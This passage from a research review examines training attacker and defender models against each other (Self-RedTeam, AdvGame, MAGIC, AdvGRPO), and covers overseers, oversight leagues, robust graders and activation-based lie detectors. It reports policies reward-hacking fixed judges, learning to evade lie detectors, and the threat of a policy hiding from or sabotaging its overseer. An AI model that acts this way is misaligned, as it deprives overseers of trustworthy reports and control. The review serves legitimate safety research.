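| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame's attacker succeeded against its own defender about as often as PAIR and TAP did, so there is less evidence here that it had stalled. GCG, whose attacks are often unreadable text, succeeded more than twice as often. A red-team model trained to write natural language can't find faults that only unreadable text exposes, however long it trains. Paulus and colleagues deliberately excluded such attacks from the contest.

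### Does training the attacker make the defender safer?

Each of the three methods has been compared with a setup in which the attacker doesn't learn to attack better. The table shows how often models gave harmful answers to disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public test set. The models and judges differ between studies, so only the figures within a row are comparable. The Self-RedTeam figures come from the 2025 version, and both of its defenders also trained on ordinary conversations.

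| Method | What replaced the learning attacker | Success rate with the replacement | Success rate with a learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | a fixed set of training prompts | 43.2% | 24.0% |
| AdvGame | an attacker that learned only the output format | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| MAGIC | a frozen attacker | 12.7% | 19.8% |

Training the attacker made the defender safer in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame but not in MAGIC. It also lowered the share of disguised harmless requests that the defender answered from 89.4% to 80.6% in Self-RedTeam, but raised it from 91.6% to 96.8% in MAGIC. In both, the defender that resisted more attacks also refused more harmless requests, so training the attacker may partly have changed how readily the defender refused, not how well it recognised harm.

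In AdvGame, the choice of which weights generate the training data mattered more than training the attacker. The two models normally learn from prompts and answers written by copies of themselves whose weights are a moving average over recent updates. When Paulus and colleagues used the latest weights instead, the success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. They suggest that averaging keeps each model from adjusting too much to the other's most recent changes.

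They also tried GRPO, the algorithm that MAGIC uses, and found that training was unstable and the defender was less safe. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues showed in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (June 2026) that GRPO can work in this setting.

### Giving the attacker a head start

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their method, AdvGRPO, to a GAN and offer no equilibrium theorem for it. The attacker and defender take turns training, ten steps each. On harmful goals, the defender gets a higher reward the less its answer serves the goal. To keep it from refusing everything, each batch also includes harmless requests, where more relevant and detailed answers get a higher reward. The attacker doesn't rewrite these requests, so unlike in Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC, the defender gets no practice with harmless requests made to look harmful.

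Helpfulness on harmless requests stayed high in every run. After training against an attacker with 7 billion weights, the defender answered 95.6% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests, compared with 99.2% before. With a 14-billion-weight attacker, the defender answered 88.8%. Every run included the reward for helpfulness, so the runs don't show how much that reward contributed to this result.

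Bullwinkel and colleagues first train the attacker alone against a fixed model, before training the attacker and defender together. They found that the defender dominates if neither model has a head start, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. The defender's safety reward then hardly varies, so the defender has little to learn from. When the attacker was pre-trained, it was ahead at first, then the defender caught up, and both models' rewards fluctuated before settling after about 500 steps.

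They repeated this comparison with three random seeds and 300 steps per run. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 21.8% of the time when the attacker had a head start and 32.1% when it didn't. The standard deviations were 5.4 and 16.9 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The larger attacker also led to a safer defender than the smaller one, with attacks succeeding 21.2% of the time instead of 31.7%. But as with Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, the safer defender refused more harmless requests.

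Although the rewards settled, the attacker's attacks narrowed to a small set of framings during training. Adding a bonus for less predictable text increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune. Another technique kept the choice of individual tokens varied but left the dominant strategy unchanged. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this narrowness is why the defender still gave harmful answers to about a quarter of the prompts in DAN, a collection of jailbreak attempts by real users. They suggest rewarding the attacker for new strategies instead of new wording.

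This result doesn't necessarily contradict the diversity that Liu and colleagues report, because they compared their attacker with one facing a static defender. A defender that keeps learning may make attacks more varied than a static one does but still too narrow, as OpenAI also found with a single defender.

### The judge that both models train against

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO all use another model, which stays fixed during training, to judge whether an attack succeeded. The attacker and defender can therefore both exploit the judge's mistakes, just as a policy can exploit a frozen reward model. AdvGame's judge normally picks the better of two responses. When Paulus and colleagues had it score each response separately instead, the success rate of WildJailbreak's attacks rose from 8.5% to 30.8%, which they attribute to reward hacking.

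MAGIC's results hint at the same problem. Its training rewards came from a safety classifier called Qwen3Guard. Before training, Qwen3Guard judged 25.0% of the original model's answers to the 320 harmful requests as harmful, and GPT-4o, which played no part in training, judged 25.6% as harmful. After training, the figures were 1.9% and 13.4%. Wen and colleagues attribute such gaps to GPT-4o's finer and stricter scale, and small differences between the two test procedures may also contribute. But a stricter scale alone doesn't easily explain a gap that was almost absent before training. The defender probably learned in part to write answers that Qwen3Guard accepts, which lowers the measured attack success rate without making the defender safer.

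## What besides learning speed can keep the overseer ahead?

An overseer that learns fast enough can stay close to its best response, but that response may still be poor. AdvGame's attacker, for example, could only find attacks written in natural language. The overseer's size, the opponents it trains against, the information it receives and the labels it learns from all affect how good its best response can be.

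### The limited-discriminator theorem

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a generator can defeat a discriminator of limited size with surprisingly little variety. If the discriminator has p weights, the generator needs only about

p log p / ε²

distinct outputs, up to constants. The objective then stays within ε of its value for pure guessing, whatever values the discriminator's weights take. This includes the best response, so removing the lag doesn't help.

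The generator in the proof replays a random sample of m real examples. For any one discriminator, the average score on the sample is close to the average on all the real data, just as a poll of random voters comes close to the national result. The chance of an error larger than ε shrinks exponentially with mε². There are infinitely many discriminators, but a tiny change in the weights barely changes the scores, so it is enough to check a finite grid of weight settings. With K values for each of the p weights, the grid has K^p points. Once mε² exceeds a multiple of log(K^p) = p log K, the two averages are almost certain to be within ε of each other for every discriminator on the grid. K has to grow with p, which produces the factor log p.

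Suppose a discriminator has 1,000 weights with 1,000 possible values each, and its scores lie between 0 and 1. There are 10^3000 such discriminators. If 350,000 real examples are drawn at random, it is almost certain that every one of these discriminators will have an average score on the sample within 0.1 of its average over all real data. Showing the discriminator more real data doesn't change this, because the limit comes from its number of weights.

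*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) used the birthday paradox to check whether this happens in practice. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. Likewise, if a generator produces a million equally likely images, a batch of about 1,200 will probably contain a repeat. The tests indicated that well-known GANs do produce distributions with fairly low variety. The method can reveal this because it compares outputs with one another, whereas an ordinary discriminator scores them one at a time.

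A second theorem by Arora and colleagues is more worrying for an overseer smaller than its policy. For any real data, they construct a generator with roughly p² weights (times a logarithm and 1/ε²) that keeps every discriminator with p weights close to guessing. A much larger policy could therefore reduce its judge to 50% accuracy without matching the reference answers. This risk is greatest for judges meant to preserve variety, such as those for music and stories.

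But neither theorem shows that a small overseer must accept bad answers. In the first proof, every output is a genuine example, and the outputs only lack variety. The number of outputs also becomes enormous for large overseers, about 350 billion for one with a billion weights by the calculation above. And the theorems show that such generators exist, not that training would find them.

### Oversight leagues and robust graders

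Oversight leagues, proposed in 2022, are a scheme for training a policy and an overseer against each other while giving the overseer extra help. The proposal makes five assumptions.

| Assumption | How it compares with the evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers won't have an exact formula for human values in time, so any overseer will be imperfect. | The experiments on joint training don't address this. |
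| A capable enough policy can game any fixed overseer, and so can a policy that keeps improving faster than its overseer. | Policies did exploit fixed judges of video and text. But capability isn't a single scale, since a judge can be strong against one trick and weak against another. |
| Human overseers can't improve fast enough to keep up. | This is untested, but automated screening can make scarce human labels go further. |
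| A policy can learn from an overseer that is slightly ahead, but only within a narrow range. | This fits judges whose scores saturate. It doesn't matter for a monitor that only blocks outputs. |
| Even a small lead for the policy is catastrophic, because the policy can use it to stay ahead. | The evidence is mixed. |

In a league, both models train against the current and past versions of their opponent. The overseer also trains against simulated future versions of the policy. Its extra training also includes two kinds of artificial example. In the first, an algorithm makes small changes to an input, chosen to make the overseer's error as large as possible. In the second, called contrastive dreaming, the algorithm can make large changes to raise the overseer's score as far as possible, and the overseer then learns to give the result a low score. This second method assumes that inputs with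 extreme scores are bad, so if some are good, it teaches the overseer false labels.

The robust grader is Stephen McAleer's idea, which Noam Brown presented on his behalf in the April 2025 talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control*. A discriminator learns to separate reward hacking from honest work, while a generator searches for behaviour that fools it. Developers know the right answer in every training case, so they can tell when the generator has succeeded. They would then use the grader to train other models and to monitor them after deployment. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), the organiser's summary of the event, lists two other approaches from the talk that could also use large amounts of computation: adding debate to reinforcement learning, and case studies of misaligned models.

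Brown's main caveat is that a grader may be robust only on tasks with known answers. The mathematics judge that Juneja and colleagues trained provides a limited test of whether robustness extends further. On SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, solvers guided by this judge scored 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher than solvers guided by ReST-MCTS, the strongest competing judge, so some skill carried over from mathematics to science. But with the weakest solver, a prompting method without a trained judge solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 43.2% for the adversarially trained judge. Science problems, like mathematics problems, have definite answers, so these results are little evidence of how well such a judge would assess honesty or good intentions.

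### Replay and populations

Replay is meant to stop the overseer from forgetting tricks that the policy has dropped. Fictitious play, an older idea from game theory, explains why it can work. Each player repeatedly chooses the best response to an equal mixture of all the opponent's past strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, these mixtures converge to a Nash equilibrium.

In the game where the overseer can check for only one of two tricks, suppose the policy has used trick A 60 times and trick B 40 times. The overseer checks for A, so the policy does better by using B until the counts are even, and then the overseer switches to checking for B. Each side still chooses either A or B on every move, and only the long-run mix of A and B settles. Developers therefore have to keep a set of past overseers, or train one overseer with enough capacity to handle the whole mix.

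In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared such schemes while developing AlphaStar, an agent that ranked above 99.8% of human players of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Elo measures playing strength. The last column shows the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training, so a low figure indicates forgetting.

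| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| current version only | 1519 | 46% |
| all past versions equally | 1143 | about 70% |
| half current version, half past versions that are hard to beat | 1540 | about 70% |

Training only against past opponents prevented forgetting but made the agent much weaker, probably because most of its games were against opponents it could already beat. The mixture avoided both problems. This suggests training an overseer on old tricks, sampled according to how often they still work.

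AlphaStar's league also contained exploiters, agents trained only to find weaknesses in others. Some played against the current main agents, and others against the whole league. Adding the first kind raised the main agent's Elo from 1540 to 1693, and adding the second raised it to 1824. A score for how well the whole league resists exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. These comparisons used one map and one match-up. The full league had twelve agents, each training on 32 specialised chips for 44 days. A similar league of large language models would be very expensive.

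Newer systems still combine these methods. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains against a league, a buffer of its own past versions and a set of players that experts deliberately designed with flaws. Developers could similarly write policies with known faults for an overseer to practise on. OpenAI also found that attackers used more varied attacks when they faced many defenders, which supports training with populations.

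A population of models can work better than one larger model. On CIFAR-10, Arora and colleagues trained five generators and five discriminators together and reached an Inception score of 7.72, compared with 7.16 for a single pair and 7.34 for a single pair about five times as large. They added generators as well as discriminators, so the gain may not come from the discriminators.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the closest test with language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a policy with 410 million weights over four rounds. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of answers, a large "gold" reward model labelled the better one in place of a human, and a new small reward model learned from these labels. They then trained the policy against the small model. The gap between the small model's scores and the gold model's narrowed over the rounds but never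 closed.

Keeping the labels from all rounds worked best, but it also gave the reward model up to four times as much data. When Wolf and colleagues drew a sample from all rounds that was no larger than the latest round's data, the result was only slightly better than using the latest round alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from having more labels rather than from including earlier rounds. Averaging the scores of past reward models also did no better than using the newest one, at least for the smallest reward models.

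### Looking ahead

Unrolled GANs give the generator a simulation of the discriminator's next updates. Oversight leagues would do the reverse, and let the overseer's training take account of how the policy will respond. In the game f(x, y) = xy, suppose the algorithm simulates K policy steps of size η before updating the overseer. The policy ends up at x − Kηy, so the overseer raises

xy − Kηy²,

and its gradient becomes x − 2Kηy. The extra term pulls y towards zero and turns the circle into an inward spiral, as a gradient penalty does.

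The same calculation shows that, in general, the simulated steps lower f by about Kη times the squared size of the policy's gradient. Since the overseer is rewarded for a high f, lookahead gives it an incentive to weaken that gradient. Lookahead may therefore suit a monitor more than a judge that has to teach the policy. It also requires simulated policy updates for every overseer update, and with language models each simulated update requires generating new answers.

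The proposal includes no experiments. The nearest evidence again comes from StarCraft. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes agents that model their opponent during a match, along with exploiters that pursue specific goals. Together, these changes improved on AlphaStar's league. But modeling an opponent during a match is different from predicting how training will change that opponent.

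### Size and compute

McAleer argues that the overseer's training should scale up along with the policy's, because more capable models will eventually outsmart small, trusted monitors. Brown considers this a valid concern but thinks a smaller model may be able to monitor a larger one, because monitoring is the easier task.

Who is right probably depends on the task. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication, while finding the two factors takes a search. A small monitor can notice that a policy has edited a test file. But a monitor may need to know as much as the policy does to recognise that a plausible medical claim is false. The theorem about limited discriminators doesn't settle this, because it concerns the variety of answers and not the quality of each one.

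Wolf and colleagues provide some evidence for both sides. Their smallest reward models had 70 million weights, about a sixth as many as the policy, and still became harder to exploit from round to round. However, their labels came from a model with 7 billion weights, so the oversight ultimately came from a much larger model. Reward models with 160 million weights did consistently better. The larger size helped most when the policy trained on the average or lowest score of several past reward models, and by the fourth round these methods came close to the best method.

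Enlarging the overseer's opponent can help too. Juneja and colleagues trained their error generator and judge with 8 or 13 billion weights each. The solvers' average accuracy was about 3.8 points higher when both models were the larger size than when both were the smaller size, and enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the judge. The researchers think this is because a larger generator produces a wider range of errors. They also suspect that their generator was too small to write errors about the conditions of theorems, which the judge often missed.

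This comparison mixes size with model generation, because the 8-billion-weight model was Llama 3.1 and the 13-billion-weight model was the older Llama 2. The finding is also limited to opponents that exist to train the judge and whose mistakes an algorithm can label. When the opponent is the policy that developers want to deploy, a larger policy provides harder examples but is also harder to oversee.

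### Information the policy lacks

An overseer doesn't have to be larger than the policy if it has more information. AlphaStar's training used a value function, a network that estimates the chance of winning and helps the algorithm work out which moves were good. This network was also given the opponent's side of the game, which was partly hidden from the agent. In tests against fixed opponents, agents won 82% of their games when the value network had this extra information during training and 22% when it didn't. A judge that has the reference answer has a similar advantage over the policy.

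Developers can read a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, added a lie detector to the stage where labellers compare answers. They found that the policy could become more honest or learn to evade the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy, how strongly training penalised moving away from the starting model, and how much the policy explored.

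*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models with up to 405 billion weights. The detector is a simple classifier that reads activations from the policy's middle layer. Answers it flags as suspicious go to an expensive, reliable labeller, and the rest go to a cheap labeller who is easier to fool. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies in the training data, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a model with 1 billion weights and 14% for the largest model.

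The detector became more useful as the policy grew, which is encouraging. But if it had still caught 99% of lies after training, undetected lies could have made up at most 1% of answers. They made up more than that, so training had evidently moved the policy towards lies that the detector missed. The developers had tried to limit this by using the detector only for labelling, so that the policy never trained directly on the detector's scores. An information advantage may therefore last longer if the overseer doesn't provide the reward.

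Changes in the data can also make the detector less reliable. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on text from other models and applied it to an 8-billion-weight model's own answers, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones when set to catch a high share of lies. Developers would therefore have to retrain the detector as the policy changes. The experiments didn't test whether reading activations can catch lies that the text doesn't reveal, which is the main reason to read them. Every lie was recognisable from the conversation, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect that a monitor reading the text would have done better.

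### Trusted labels

Labels connect the overseer's objective to the truth. The robust grader depends on them, as did the improvement from round to round in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Reliable labels are expensive, so it matters a great deal how accurately the screening picks which cases to label.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 answers are deceptive, and a detector catches 90 of them. In tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, a detector trained on the right kind of data wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama models. That adds about 3 answers, so the expert has to review about 93 instead of all 1,000. A detector trained on a different dataset wrongly flagged up to 67% of honest answers from Qwen models. At the 67% rate, the expert would have to review 693 answers and would lose most of the saving.

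They also tried rejecting every flagged answer without review. When there were few false alarms, this worked about as well as using the expensive labeller. It needed no trusted labels during the policy's training, though developers still needed reliable labels to train the detector.

### Does a zero-sum game rule out collusion?

According to the proposal for oversight leagues, the policy and overseer won't collude because they can't both win a zero-sum game. This is correct when the payoffs are zero-sum, but in few practical systems are they. The league itself gives the overseer extra objectives, so some outcomes may be better for both models than others.

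In the game that Juneja and colleagues designed, the generator's and judge's payoffs add up to 1 when the judge catches an error the generator wrote, and to 0 when the judge accepts it. Training both models on their total reward would therefore encourage the generator to write obvious errors, which the judge would catch but learn very little from. Training each model on its own reward discourages this, because the generator gains by fooling the judge.

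Even exactly opposed rewards leave some problems unsolved, such as the shared weights and exploitable fixed judges in some of the red-team experiments. The rewards also determine only what training reinforces, so they don't guarantee that the finished models will keep opposing each other in new situations.

### Is a lost lead gone for good?

Wolf and colleagues tested part of the claim that if the policy gets ahead, even briefly, the overseer can't regain the lead. They compared three starting points for the policy in each new round: the original model, the policy from the previous round, and a blend that moved only part of the way towards that policy.

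Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When the policy continued from the previous round, it exploited the reward model again in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model kept learning from new labels. Its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which leaves reinforcement learning few different answers to learn from. Blending gave steady improvement on average, but the runs with the worst exploitation didn't recover.

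If a policy is damaged so badly that further training can't repair it, the developers can go back to a saved copy and keep the improved overseer, losing only the computation. Sometimes they don't need to go back. In Damani and colleagues' number puzzles, for example, the judge reversed an early rise in cheating.

The league proposal is meant for a more dangerous case, in which the policy uses its lead to hide from the overseer or sabotage its training. No policy in these experiments did this deliberately. A saved copy would help only if the developers noticed the problem without relying on the outpaced overseer, still had a copy from before the problem began, and had kept the policy from doing lasting harm in the meantime.
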